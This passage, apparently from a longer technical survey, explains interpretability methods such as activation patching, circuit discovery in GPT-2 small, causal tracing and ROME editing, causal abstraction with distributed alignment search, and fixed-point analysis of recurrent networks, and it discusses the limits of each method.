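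The prediction needs a task with a suitable symmetry. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) notes that other modular operations are harder to analyse, partly because some have no known exact algorithm. The symmetry can also come from the text rather than the computation. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026) shows that how often two months appear together in text depends mainly on the interval between them, and that this alone is enough to arrange their embeddings in a circle. *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (2026) extends the result to other symmetry groups. For questions about months, the symmetry of the task suggests waves with a period of 12. Llama does represent the months in a circle, but it does the addition in base 10, so even a correct argument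 from symmetry has to be checked with interventions.

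## Locating the parts a behaviour depends on

The researchers who explained how a network does modular addition knew which frequencies to remove when they tested their account. For most behaviours, researchers don't know in advance which components matter, so they intervene on hundreds of them in turn and record which interventions change the output. They took this practice from neuroscience, where researchers damage or silence part of a brain and observe what the animal can no longer do, and from mediation analysis, which epidemiologists and social scientists use to estimate how much of a cause's effect passes through a particular intermediate step.

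### Total, direct and indirect effects

Suppose a trial assigns people at random to an exercise programme, and the programme lowers their blood pressure. Part of the effect may come from weight loss and the rest from other changes in the body. Let Y(x, m) be a person's blood pressure with treatment x and weight m, and let M(x) be the weight the person would have under treatment x. With x = 1 for exercise and x = 0 for none, the three effects are:

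- Total effect: Y(1, M(1)) − Y(0, M(0))
- Direct effect: Y(1, M(0)) − Y(0, M(0))
- Indirect effect: Y(0, M(1)) − Y(0, M(0))

The indirect effect is the change in blood pressure we would see if someone did not exercise but had the weight that exercise would have given them. Nobody can observe their blood pressure in that situation, Y(0, M(1)), because each person either exercises or does not. Researchers estimate it from other people, assuming that nothing unmeasured affects both weight and blood pressure. Diet affects both, so they would have to measure it. Randomising exercise does not solve this problem, because the trial did not also randomise weight.

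In a neural network, x is the input, M is an internal activation and Y is the output. A researcher can compute Y(0, M(1)) by running the network on one input while inserting the activation recorded on another. Confounding can't arise, because the researcher sets the activation directly and every other part of the network stays the same. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, point out that the effect is exact for a fixed pair of inputs, but that an average over all inputs of a given kind is still an estimate. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* adds that the indirect effect has a unique value, but a large value does not establish that the component is *the* place where the computation happens.

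### Activation patching step by step

Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe the procedure as three runs of the model:

1. Clean run: give the model "The Eiffel Tower is in" and store its activations.
2. Corrupted run: give it "The Colosseum is in" and record the output.
3. Patched run: repeat the corrupted run, but replace one component's activation with the stored one.

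If the answer moves from "Rome" towards "Paris", that component carries information that matters for the answer. Let D be the model's score for "Paris" minus its score for "Rome". The usual measure of the effect is

(D_patched − D_corrupted) / (D_clean − D_corrupted)

which is 0 if the patch changes nothing and 1 if it fully restores the answer. In an ablation, zero is an arbitrary replacement value, since later components may rely on the usual output of the one removed.

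Zhang and Nanda found that the other choices can change the result considerably:

| Choice | Options | Effect on the result |
|---|---|---|
| How to corrupt the prompt | Add random noise to the embeddings of the key words, or swap in similar words | For facts in GPT-2 XL, noise gave a peak in the middle layers two to five times higher |
| What to measure | Probability of the right answer, or the score difference D | Probability can miss components that work against the right answer |
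| How many layers to patch at once | One, or several neighbours | Patching 3, 5 or 10 layers together gave peaks 1.4 to 1.75 times higher than adding up the single-layer effects |

Measuring probability can miss some components because probability cannot fall below zero. If corruption has already reduced the right answer's probability to 3%, a harmful component can lower it by at most three more percentage points, which is easy to overlook among ordinary fluctuations. Zhang and Nanda recommend swapping words and measuring the score difference where possible, and patching single layers before several together.

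### A circuit for choosing the right name

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) reports the best-known success of this approach, a circuit in GPT-2 small that completes sentences such as "Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with the indirect object, "Mary". The model gives the indirect object a higher probability than the subject, "John", in 99.3% of such sentences.

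The team studied attention heads, the separate units that make up an attention layer. They introduced path patching, which replaces a head's output only along chosen routes, so that they could separate a head's direct influence on a later component from its influence through other heads. They began with the heads that directly affect the output and worked backwards. The result was a circuit of 26 of the model's 144 heads, in seven classes. Its main steps are:

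1. At the second "John", duplicate token heads attend to the first "John" and mark the name as a repeat.
2. S-inhibition heads carry this mark to the end of the sentence, where it reduces later heads' attention to "John".
3. Name mover heads attend to the remaining name, "Mary", and copy it to the output.

Separate tests supported these labels. When the team passed names through the weights of the three name movers, the same name came out among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. If the model finds the answer by discarding the repeated name, repeating "Mary" should also confuse it. Adding a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" raised the error rate from 0.7% to 23.4%, whereas the rate was 0.4% with an extra mention of "John". The team concede that someone could have thought of this trick without knowing about the circuit.

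To test the circuit as a whole, Wang and colleagues replaced every head outside it with its average output over sentences with unrelated names. The average score difference between the two names fell from 3.56 to 3.10, so the circuit kept 87% of the model's performance. However, this test does not show whether parts are missing, because a smaller circuit without several classes of heads came within 0.1 of the full model, closer than the full circuit did.

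They therefore also tested completeness. Let F be the average score difference, M the model and C the circuit. If C contains everything the model uses, then removing any set of heads K from both should leave them performing alike:

|F(C without K) − F(M without K)| ≈ 0

The gap was small when the team removed random sets of heads or whole classes of them. But when they searched for the worst K, adding one head at a time, they found gaps of up to 3.09, or 87% of the original score difference. The circuit is therefore incomplete, and the sets that produced these large gaps had no obvious meaning. The circuit also covers only attention heads. The team left the MLP layers running, and the model could not do the task without them.

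Zhang and Nanda later used the same task to compare patching methods. Every head they detected belonged to the published circuit, which gives it some independent support. But they missed most of the name movers when they corrupted only the second "John", and found all three with almost every technique when they corrupted the other two names. Noise also disturbed the circuit. Name movers normally give 58% of their attention to the right name, but with noise they gave the two names 26% and 21%. Restoring the S-inhibition heads recovered all of the score difference after a word swap, but only about half of it after noise. Under two of the three metrics, noise made a helpful head look harmful.

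### Backup heads and overdetermination

Wang and colleagues expected the model to fail when they removed all three name movers at once, but the score difference fell by only 5%. Other heads, most of which had contributed little before, now copied the name. The team labelled eight of these backup name movers and suggested that they arose from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network. Dropout can't be the whole explanation, because McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found in *The Hydra Effect* that other layers also compensate for an ablated attention layer in language models trained without dropout.

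A behaviour is overdetermined if several causes are each enough to produce it. The smallest example is the network described earlier, in which units A and B both copy the input X and the output is 1 if either unit is 1. The circuits {A} and {B} fit equally well until a researcher sets A or B individually. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proves that, without such a test, no rule that treats A and B alike can choose between the two circuits, because swapping the units leaves the network unchanged.

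The example also shows why the direction of patching matters. Suppose the clean input is 1 and the corrupted input is 0. A researcher can disrupt the clean run by inserting A's corrupted value, or repair the corrupted run by inserting A's clean value:

| Output is 1 if | Disrupting A alone | Restoring A alone |
|---|---|---|
| A or B is 1 | Changes nothing | Restores the whole output |
| A and B are both 1 | Destroys the output | Changes nothing |

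A researcher who only disrupts units in the "or" network would conclude that neither unit matters, while one who only restores them would credit each with 100% of the effect. The measured indirect effects are correct in both cases. Someone who does not know how a network combines its parts should patch in both directions, disrupting units and restoring them.

Lesion studies have a related problem. In the zebra finches mentioned earlier, sudden silencing made a brain region look more important for song than permanent damage did. In a network with backup heads, ablation instead makes the removed heads look less important than they normally are, because the backups compensate within the same run, without relearning anything. Hu and colleagues note that the amount of compensation also varies between inputs. An ablation effect always combines what the component did with how the rest of the system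 responds to losing it.

Neuroscientists have dealt with redundancy by silencing several parts together. Hu and colleagues describe an experiment on mice preparing to make a movement, which involves a motor area in each half of the brain. When researchers briefly silenced one area, its activity soon returned to normal, apparently because the other area restored it. When they silenced both, activity did not recover before the movement was due. The worst-case search in GPT-2 small applies the same idea, but trying every combination is impractical, since even 26 heads have about 67 million subsets.

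### Where a fact is and where to edit it

The best-known false inference from patching concerns how models recall facts. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced causal tracing, which adds noise to the subject of a prompt, such as "The Space Needle" in "The Space Needle is in downtown", and then restores one internal state at a time. Across 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the state at layer 15, at the last token of the subject, recovered 8.7 points. At the same token, restoring MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring attention outputs recovered only 1.6. The team proposed that MLP layers in the middle of the model recall facts about the subject.

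They tested this by rewriting facts with a method called ROME. It treats one weight matrix W in an MLP layer as a lookup table that turns a key k, representing the subject, into a value v, representing what the model knows about it. To attach a new value v* to the key k*, ROME sets

W_new = W + Λ(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ

C describes how keys vary in ordinary text, and the vector Λ is scaled so that W_new k* = v*. The formula changes the values of other keys as little as possible. After such an edit, the model places the Space Needle in Paris. ROME succeeded on 99.8% of the facts in one standard test, which seemed to confirm that the team had found where the model stored the facts.

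Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, checked this fact by fact. They traced 652 facts in the model GPT-J and edited each one at nine different layers. If tracing finds where a fact is stored, an edit should work better at layers where that fact has a large tracing effect. At layer 6, ROME's default, the correlation between the two was −0.13, and at most layers it was close to zero. They also calculated how much of the variation in edit success they could predict:

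| Predictor | Variation explained |
|---|---|
| Which layer they edited | 94.7% |
| Tracing effect at that layer | 1.6% |
| Both | 94.8% |

ROME's average success was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, so there was little variation within most layers for tracing to explain. The poor result at the last layer probably accounts for much of the 94.7%. The main problem for the original inference is that edits work at almost every layer, so a successful edit at layer 6 is no evidence that the fact was stored there. Tracing also added little for other editing methods and for tasks such as erasing or strengthening a fact, at most 3.2 percentage points beyond what the choice of layer explained.

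Hase and colleagues conclude that tracing measures where information about the answer is present during a run, while editing tests where a change can override that information. They defend part of the original finding, because tracing pointed to the last token of the subject, and ROME does work better there on average than at other tokens. Meng and colleagues had conjectured that any of the middle MLP layers could store any fact, which would explain some of the freedom in choosing which layer to edit.

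Later results on editing are mixed. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) studied two models, LLaDA and Dream, that fill in masked words instead of writing from left to right. The correlation between tracing and editing results across layers was 0.98 in LLaDA but 0.33 in Dream. These correlations concern which layers are good to edit in general, so even the high one is consistent with the finding that tracing a particular fact is little help in choosing where to edit it. *Precise Localization of Memories* (2025) reports that locating individual neurons led to better edits than methods based on causal tracing, though the edited models' text was somewhat less fluent. This result supports locating facts more finely, but not editing the layers that tracing picks out.

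Even for a single fact, the traced layer may change with the wording of the prompt. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) traced the Eiffel Tower's location to layer 16 with one wording, and to layers 12 and 20 with two others. This is only one example, but the place where a fact is stored should not move when someone rephrases the question. The restored states do affect the answer, although the peak is much weaker after word swaps than after noise. But it is false confidence to claim that facts are stored in the traced layers and that people should therefore edit them there.

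### How much discovered circuits vary

Researchers now usually search for circuits automatically. They estimate the indirect effect of every connection, average the estimates over many prompts and keep the connections with the largest effects. Méloux and colleagues measured how much the result depends on the prompts and settings. When they computed exact effects in GPT-2 small, a connection's effect typically varied between prompts by about half its average size. With edge attribution patching, which uses gradients to estimate the effects faster, the variation was often larger than the average.

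They then resampled the prompts 100 times, repeating the whole search each time. The mean overlap between two circuits, measured as shared connections divided by all connections in either, was 0.56 across models and tasks. At that overlap, two circuits with 100 connections each would share about 72. The team tentatively suggest 0.8 as the minimum for calling a circuit stable.

Changing the settings could matter far more. In a version of Llama with about a billion parameters, the team looked for the circuit that completes a date range with a later year. Two settings of the same method gave circuits of 10 and 28 connections, with only 3 in common. Each circuit disagreed with the full model on about a fifth of the prompts, so the team could not choose between them on accuracy. On the indirect object task, two methods gave circuits that shared 1 connection out of 14, but this is weaker evidence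 of rival explanations because both circuits disagreed with the model on 69% of prompts.

Part of this variation is estimation error, which better methods can reduce. The standard method multiplies the total change in an activation between the corrupted and clean inputs by the average gradient between them. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, instead multiply the gradient at each step by the change during that step. When the prompts were resampled, their circuits overlapped with one another at least as much as the standard ones did, and were about as accurate. They also explain that a good circuit can score very badly on a single prompt because the usual score divides the circuit's effect by the model's, and so can become extreme when the model's effect is small.

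Differences in circuits between wordings are harder to remove. Wu and colleagues found the important connections separately for each of 1,000 prompts that test whether GPT-2 small matches a verb to a singular or plural noun. The sentence templates fell into two groups, and circuits overlapped substantially within each group but hardly at all between them. Wu and colleagues also saw a similar dependence on templates in the indirect object task, so the single circuit that Wang and colleagues found by averaging over 15 templates may combine several. Training models to use fewer connections did not remove this dependence. Méloux and colleagues, however, had found an average overlap of about 0.80 after paraphrasing, perhaps because they compared circuits averaged over many prompts, which can hide differences between prompts.

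Joshi and colleagues therefore argue that a circuit study can claim only that a particular ablation changed the behaviour on the prompts tested. It does not show that the circuit is the only explanation or that it will hold on other prompts. Broader claims may still be possible about the algorithm a network uses. Hu and colleagues cite studies in which the algorithm stayed fairly constant across training and model sizes while the components that carried it out changed. To test such a claim, researchers have to compare the network with the proposed algorithm itself, using a method called causal abstraction.

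## Testing whether a network implements a proposed algorithm

Causal abstraction is a theory of when a detailed system carries out a simpler procedure. It builds on structural causal models, in which every variable has a rule that computes its value from other variables. Networks and algorithms both fit this description, although a network has thousands of variables (its activations) and an algorithm may have three or four. An intervention replaces one variable's rule with a fixed value and leaves the other rules unchanged. An algorithm is an abstraction of a network if the algorithm's variables can be paired with parts of the network so that matching interventions have matching effects.

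Let τ be the translation from the network's states to the values of the algorithm's variables. The condition is that, for every input x and every intervention I that τ can translate,

τ(network(x, I)) = algorithm(τ(x), τ(I))

Intervening on the network and translating the result must give the same values as translating first and then intervening on the algorithm.

### Swapping a sum

Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, explain the test with a network that adds three numbers, x, y and z. One possible algorithm first computes s = x + y and then adds z. Suppose researchers suspect that a certain group of neurons holds s. They can check with an interchange intervention, which is activation patching carried out on the network and the algorithm in parallel:

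1. Choose a base input, (1, 2, 3), and a source input, (4, 5, 6).
2. In the algorithm, s is 9 on the source. Insert this 9 into the base run, which then gives 9 + 3 = 12.
3. Run the network on the source and store the activations of the suspected neurons.
4. Run the network on the base with the stored activations inserted, and check whether it outputs 12.

Ordinary patching only measures whether the output moves towards the source's answer. Here the algorithm predicts 12, which differs from the correct answers to both inputs (6 and 15).

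One successful swap doesn't confirm the hypothesis, because the network would also output 12 (4 + 2 + 6) if the neurons held x and z instead of x and y. The source (9, 5, 4) distinguishes the two hypotheses, because the output would be 17 if the neurons held x and y but 15 if they held x and z. The x and y hypothesis is right only if the network matches the algorithm on every pair of base and source. With single digits, there are 1,000 inputs and therefore a million pairs.

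Large networks rarely match a proposed algorithm perfectly, so researchers report interchange-intervention accuracy, the share of input pairs for which the network and the algorithm give the same output after the swap. On a balanced yes-or-no task, guessing gives about 50%.

Geiger and colleagues applied the method to a difficult task about logical relations between sentences containing words such as "every", "no" and "not". A classifier based on BERT got 88% of the answers right and partly matched an algorithm that works up from words to phrases. An LSTM got 46% right and showed no such structure. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) returns to adding three numbers, this time with a trained GPT-2 small. To illustrate the problem of explanations that are only partly faithful, it compares five candidates at each layer: no numbers added yet, each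 of the three possible pairs added, or all three added.

### Learning where to look

The early version of the method tried out groups of neurons one after another. It could not find a variable that shares its neurons with other variables. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, give a small example. A network has to compute "p and q", where each input is 0 or 1. Its two neurons hold

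h₁ = 0.94p − 0.34q

h₂ = 0.34p + 0.94q

and it answers yes if h₁ + h₂ is above 1.8. It is always right. Suppose we pair p with h₁ and choose the base p = 0, q = 1 and the source p = 1, q = 1. The algorithm answers yes once p becomes 1. In the network, inserting the source's h₁ gives 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, so it answers no and the algorithm seems to be wrong.

The only problem is that the network has rotated the inputs by 20°. If we rotate the activations back, the new coordinates are p and q. If we then swap the p coordinate and return to the original axes, we get 0.60 + 1.28 = 1.88, and the network outputs yes.

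Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns this rotation. It computes the new activations as

h_new = R⁻¹[(1 − D)R h_base + D R h_source]

where R is the rotation and D selects the coordinates to swap. Gradient descent adjusts R so that the network's outputs after swaps match the algorithm's, while the network's weights stay fixed. Researchers originally had to choose the number of coordinates themselves. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) introduced Boundless DAS, which learns the number as well, and applied it to the language model Alpaca.

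Geiger and colleagues tested DAS on a task that psychologists use to study abstract reasoning. The network receives two pairs of objects and should answer yes if the objects match in both pairs or in neither. The answer is yes for (A, A, B, B) and (A, B, C, D), and no for (A, B, C, C). The natural algorithm first checks whether the objects in each pair are the same, then compares the two results. In the first layer of a small network, DAS found a rotation with 100% accuracy for this algorithm, while the best result for groups of neurons was 73%. An algorithm that only stores the first object scored 52%. These figures are the best of three runs on the training pairs.

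A proposed algorithm can score perfectly and still misdescribe the network. The team also studied a BERT model that judges whether one sentence implies another when the two differ by a single word. DAS found a subspace that behaved exactly like a variable for whether one word implies the other, as "dog" implies "mammal". But a second rotation split this subspace almost perfectly (98%) into two parts that stored the identities of the two words, so the subspace did not represent the relation itself. The same check scored 51% on the task with pairs of objects, so that network does seem to represent sameness.

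DAS also did best at locating variables on the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which Aaron Mueller and colleagues released in 2025. Sparse autoencoder features did no better than plain neurons. However, DAS trains on the kind of swap that the benchmark uses for scoring, which gives it an advantage over methods that don't use the algorithm.

### Swaps that take an unnatural route

In 2023 Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues showed that a swap can have the predicted effect by a route that the network does not normally use. A network with three neurons is enough to see how. The input x is +1 or −1. Neuron A copies x, but nothing reads it. Neuron B is 0 on every input, although the output would respond to it. Neuron C also copies x, and

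output = sign(C + 2B)

Swapping A alone or B alone doesn't change the output. But suppose we swap along the direction halfway between them, with the base x = −1 and the source x = +1. A moves from −1 to 0, B moves from 0 to 1, and the output becomes the sign of −1 + 2, which is positive. The reverse swap works too, so this direction has an accuracy of 100%, even though the network normally computes its answer from C. The swap uses information from A, which doesn't affect the output, to change B, which is normally inactive.

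Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues replied in 2024 that such illusions may come from particular ways of evaluating DAS and depend on how one defines a cause, according to the summary in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025). Atticus Geiger, who led the work on DAS, is an author of both the criticism and the reply. In the three-neuron example, the disagreement is partly about which claim is being made, since the direction can control the output even though the network doesn't use it to do so.

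B is never 1 when the network runs normally. In *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* (2025), Grant, Han and colleagues asked how often interventions produce states that do not occur naturally. Suppose a network's natural activations fill a disc of radius r. If we combine the horizontal coordinate of the rightmost point with the vertical coordinate of the top point, the result is r√2 from the centre, outside the disc. They proved that some swap of coordinates between natural activations gives a point outside the natural region, unless that region is a box with sides parallel to the axes. They also measured a shift away from natural activations for three common methods, including Boundless DAS and sparse autoencoders.

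Such a shift can be harmless. If the next layer's weights W cancel a change v, so that Wv = 0, nothing downstream can respond to it. Grant and colleagues also construct a harmful case. A network adds up three ReLU units and assigns an input to class A if the total is positive. A researcher calculates the average difference between the activations for A and B and adds it to those for B:

| Input | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Total |
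|---|---|---|---|---|
| First A input | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Second A input | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Either B input | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First B input, shifted | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Second B input, shifted | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

Both shifted inputs switch to class A, as the researcher expected. But the first switches only because of unit 3, which is inactive on every natural input. In an extended version of the network, this extra activity has no visible effect in some contexts and produces a third answer in others. Finding every such context by testing is impractical.

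To reduce the problem, Grant and colleagues added a term to the DAS training objective that pulls swapped activations towards natural ones with the same variable values. In a language model with 7 billion parameters, giving this term a small weight reduced the shift without lowering accuracy. In artificial data, rotations that produced smaller shifts worked better on classes left out of training. The team cautions that a smaller shift makes hidden routes less likely but does not rule them out.

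### Matching any network to any algorithm

A rotation is a fairly strict kind of map, but the theory does not require one. The general definition in *Causal Abstraction* (2023) allows any reversible change of coordinates. Sutter and colleagues proved that the test then becomes empty. Any network that meets five assumptions can be matched perfectly to any algorithm for its task:

1. The possible inputs can be numbered, as texts and digital images can.
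2. Different inputs produce different activations at every layer.
3. At every layer, each possible answer has some activation vector that leads to it.
4. The network has enough layers and neurons to fit the algorithm's steps in order, with at least one spare neuron in each layer.
5. The network solves the task.

The assumptions are mild. The second almost certainly holds for transformers with random weights, if we ignore rounding. The third can fail in language models with large vocabularies, though this seems rare in practice.

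The addition task shows how the proof works. Every input produces a different activation vector, so a map can give each input its own code and write that code into every new coordinate. We can then treat one coordinate as representing s, because s can be computed from the code.

In a swap, the coordinate for s receives the code of (4, 5, 6), while the others keep the code of (1, 2, 3). No input produces this mixture, so we can choose which activation vector the map turns it back into. We choose one that makes the network output 12, which the third assumption guarantees exists. There is always an unused vector available, because there are only countably many mixtures but uncountably many vectors. Doing this for every mixture gives an accuracy of 100%.

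The map is therefore a giant lookup table that does the addition itself, and the network only outputs the result. Requiring activations to look natural would not solve the problem, because the map could produce a vector very close to the one for (5, 4, 3), whose sum is also 12.

### Experiments with more flexible maps

The theorem shows that a suitable map exists, but not that anyone can learn it from limited data. Sutter and colleagues therefore trained reversible neural networks as maps and compared them with rotations. On the task with pairs of objects, rotations did much worse at the third layer than at the first, as in the original study. A ten-layer map was nearly perfect at every layer, which removed the apparent evidence about where the network represents its judgements. With the most complex map, even a network with random weights reached over 80%. This result goes beyond the theorem,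 because an untrained network does not solve the task.

The team also tested Pythia models with 31 to 410 million parameters on the indirect object task, in which a language model has to name the person who receives something. Their algorithm first determines whether the order of the names is ABAB ("A and B … A gave it to") or ABBA, then picks the answer. Only the models with at least 160 million parameters learned the task, yet the map reached 100% accuracy on models of every size when their weights were random. It was slightly less accurate on the two smallest models after training.

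Testing the maps at different stages of training was more informative. The largest model began to learn the task at around step 3,000. An eight-layer map was almost perfect at every stage, including before training, while maps with one or two layers became perfect only as training went on. Rotations came close to perfect only in the fully trained model, and their accuracy roughly followed the model's own. Researchers can therefore learn little about a network from high accuracy alone, but they may learn a good deal from finding the simplest map that achieves it.

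Sutter and colleagues found this intuitive but could not turn it into a formal rule. Rotations sometimes scored higher than the model itself, so they may also learn part of the task. Powerful probes had the same problem, and Hewitt and Liang's random-label control was one response to it. In 2024 Aryaman Arora and colleagues applied that control to causal abstraction.

Another check is to test the maps on unfamiliar inputs. They worked on new sentences, but their accuracy was low when the sentences contained names that had not appeared in training. A map that captured the model's own variable for the order of the names should have worked on new names too.

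### What could justify a simple map

The philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle had long before raised a similar problem, arguing that, on a loose enough definition, almost any physical object carries out any computation. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) regard the theorem as a stronger version of this argument and largely accept it. They hold that a network implements, in a minimal sense, every algorithm that some map fits, because the map gives control over the network. But they deny that every such implementation is a good explanation.

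On their account, a good explanation predicts what the network will do in new situations. A variable that the network itself uses should make such predictions possible, but a lookup table cannot. They cite work by Jing Huang and colleagues, who located variables using only linear maps and found that this helped predict a model's behaviour on variants of a task. For instance, a model that checks whether a price lies in a certain range might receive the price in a different currency.

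Geiger and colleagues also note that nobody has yet found a causal variable that a pretrained language model encodes non-linearly. The days of the week form a circle, but they are not an exception because the circle lies in a two-dimensional subspace that a rotation can isolate. Small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences do encode variables non-linearly, storing each symbol in the direction of a vector and the symbol's position in the sequence in the vector's length.

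This somewhat supports using rotations, but less than it seems to, because most of the searches assumed linear maps and could have missed anything else. Geiger and colleagues also understate the practical problem when they write that reversible networks could not learn the maps in the theorem. That was true for the algorithm that stores the first object, where every map stayed near 50%, but the maps learned for the other algorithms were often nearly perfect.

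Several explanations may remain even when the choice of map is justified. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) showed that different algorithms can fit the same network, and that one algorithm can fit different subspaces of it.

### Matching claims to evidence

Causal inference also offers a way to check whether a claim goes further than its evidence. Joshi and colleagues sort interpretability claims using the causal hierarchy of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, which has three rungs:

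| Rung | Question | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Association | Do A and B occur together? | A probe predicts refusals from a layer's activations |
| Intervention | Does changing A change B? | Patching the layer changes how often the model refuses |
| Counterfactual | For this input, would B have been different if A had been? | A certain change would have made the model refuse a jailbreak that succeeded |

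Evidence for a weaker claim does not by itself support a stronger one. In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers, researchers judged that about half could be read as stronger than their evidence. Typical cases were claims that a layer "encodes" a property when the property had only been decoded from it, or that a set of components was "the circuit" after it had been patched. The researchers inferred the strength of each claim largely from its verbs, so some of these cases may reflect loose wording rather than a mistaken conclusion.

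Counterfactual questions, the third rung of Pearl's causal ladder, are easier to answer for networks than in medicine, because researchers can rerun the same prompt with one activation changed. The result holds for that prompt and that change, but it doesn't show that only the changed part could have produced the effect. In GPT-2 small, for example, backup heads can take over when the heads that normally do a task are disabled.

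Structural causal models let interpretability researchers state exactly a claim such as "the network adds x and y first" and run an experiment that can refute it. These causal models don't explain how networks encode variables. Researchers have to construct the variables from activations, whereas in a medical trial, variables such as exercise and weight are defined before the analysis begins. A flexible enough construction will fit any algorithm, so an interchange-intervention accuracy is informative only relative to an assumption about encoding, such as linearity. The accuracy is much easier to judge if the study fixed the type of map from activations to variables in advance and also reports the accuracy on an untrained network and on values not used to train the map.

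## Treating a network as a dynamical system

Causal abstraction can only test an algorithm that someone has already proposed, but researchers who study recurrent networks can often start without one. A recurrent network applies the same rule at every step, which makes it a dynamical system, and mathematicians have studied such systems for more than a century.

A recurrent network reads its input one item at a time. After each item, it computes a new activation vector h from the old one and the input x:

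h ← F(h, x)

The set of all possible vectors h is the network's state space, and a run of the network traces a path through it. A fixed point is a state that the rule leaves unchanged while the input stays constant, so F(h) = h. It is stable if the network returns to it after a small disturbance and unstable if the disturbance grows. A stable fixed point is also called an attractor. A network can also settle into a limit cycle, a closed loop of states that it repeats.

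A single neuron with the rule h ← tanh(2h) has three fixed points, at 0 and about ±0.96. Near 0, each step doubles any deviation, so 0 is unstable. Near the other two, each step shrinks a deviation to about a sixth of its size, so both are attractors. The neuron can therefore store one bit. A brief input pushes it to one side of 0, and it stays there after the input ends.

### Finding fixed points and reading eigenvalues

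Running this neuron forward leads to one of its attractors, but almost never to 0. Unstable points matter in larger networks because they help determine which attractor the network will reach. Sussillo and Barak (2012), in *Opening the Black Box*, introduced a search that finds both kinds. For a network that runs in discrete steps, it works as follows:

1. Collect many states that the network passes through while doing its task.
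2. Starting from each one, adjust h to minimise q(h) = ½|F(h) − h|². This is half the squared length of the network's next step, so it is zero only at a fixed point.
3. At each point h* found, calculate the matrix J of the derivatives of F. Close to h*, a small deviation d changes approximately by d ← Jd.
4. Calculate the eigenvalues of J. Each is the factor λ by which a deviation in a particular direction grows or shrinks at every step.

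After t steps, a deviation in that direction has been multiplied by λᵗ. Its time constant, the number of steps it takes to shrink to about 37% of its original size, is

τ = 1 / |ln|λ||

For λ = 0.99, τ is about 100 steps:

| Eigenvalue | Time constant | Deviation left after 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 9.5 steps | 0.003% |
| 0.99 | 99.5 steps | 37% |
| 0.999 | 999.5 steps | 90% |
| 1.01 | Grows | 270% |

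Small errors in eigenvalues near 1 matter a great deal, because a memory lasts ten times longer with an eigenvalue of 0.999 than with one of 0.99. Eigenvalues can also be complex numbers, which come in pairs and make the deviation rotate as it grows or shrinks.

Sussillo and Barak tried the method on a network of 1,000 neurons with three inputs and three outputs. Each output had to show whether the last pulse on its own input was +1 or −1, so the network had eight combinations to remember. The search found 26 fixed points, eight of which were attractors, one for each combination. Most of the others were saddles, which attract the state from almost every direction but repel it along one. When the researchers gradually increased the size of a pulse, the network's path came closer to a saddle and then crossed to the next memory. Two of the unstable points had no obvious use.

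The search also finds slow points, where q is small but not zero. A network trained to average its last two inputs had only two true fixed points, but stored the two values on a sheet of slow points. The state drifts along such a sheet too slowly to matter within one trial.

### Counting words along a line

These tasks were artificial, but *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics* (Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues, 2019) applied the method to networks that classify reviews as positive or negative. In an LSTM trained on Yelp reviews, two or three directions accounted for about 90% of the variation in the state. The state of an untrained LSTM, used as a null model, varied in many more directions.

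The search found about 500 approximate fixed points, which lay along a line. A word such as "delicious" moved the state towards one end and "mediocre" towards the other, while neutral words hardly moved it. Without input, the state quickly settled near the line and then barely moved, an arrangement called a line attractor. Deviations along the line decayed with a time constant of about 1,000 words, and the average review had about 175, so the final position still reflected the opening words. The output weights measure the position along the line, so the network in effect keeps a running count of positive and negative words.

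Counting accounts for most of the accuracy. A simple classifier that ignores word order got 93.4% of the Yelp reviews right, compared with 95.1% for the LSTM, and on a set of film reviews it beat all four kinds of recurrent network that the team trained. But counting doesn't explain how a network handles "not bad". *How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis* (2020) studied this in a toy task where "extremely" strengthened the next word and "not" affected the next four. The trained network again had a line attractor, along with other directions that decayed quickly and carried the short-lived effects of these two words.

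The linear approximation is better for understanding the network than for replacing it. Its error was about 10% for a single step, but errors built up over a review, and the approximation classified reviews much less accurately than the LSTM did.

*Interpretability of the Intent Detection Problem* (2026) describes earlier findings that the attractors for N classes form a simplex with N − 1 dimensions, which is a line for two classes, a triangle for three and a tetrahedron for four.

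### What separately trained networks have in common

All four kinds of network used nearly the same mechanism to classify sentiment. Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues made a larger comparison in *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks* (2019). They trained 2,880 networks on each of three tasks, varying the architecture, activation function, size and random seed. They used a form of CCA to compare the networks' geometry. They also turned each network's fixed points into a graph showing which points lead to which, and compared the graphs.

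The geometry depended heavily on the architecture and activation function. On one task, trained ReLU networks looked more like untrained ReLU networks than like trained networks with a different activation function. The graphs varied much less. But the comparison required equal numbers of fixed points, so it excluded networks with an unusual number. These made up less than 10% of the total, but they were the most likely to work differently.

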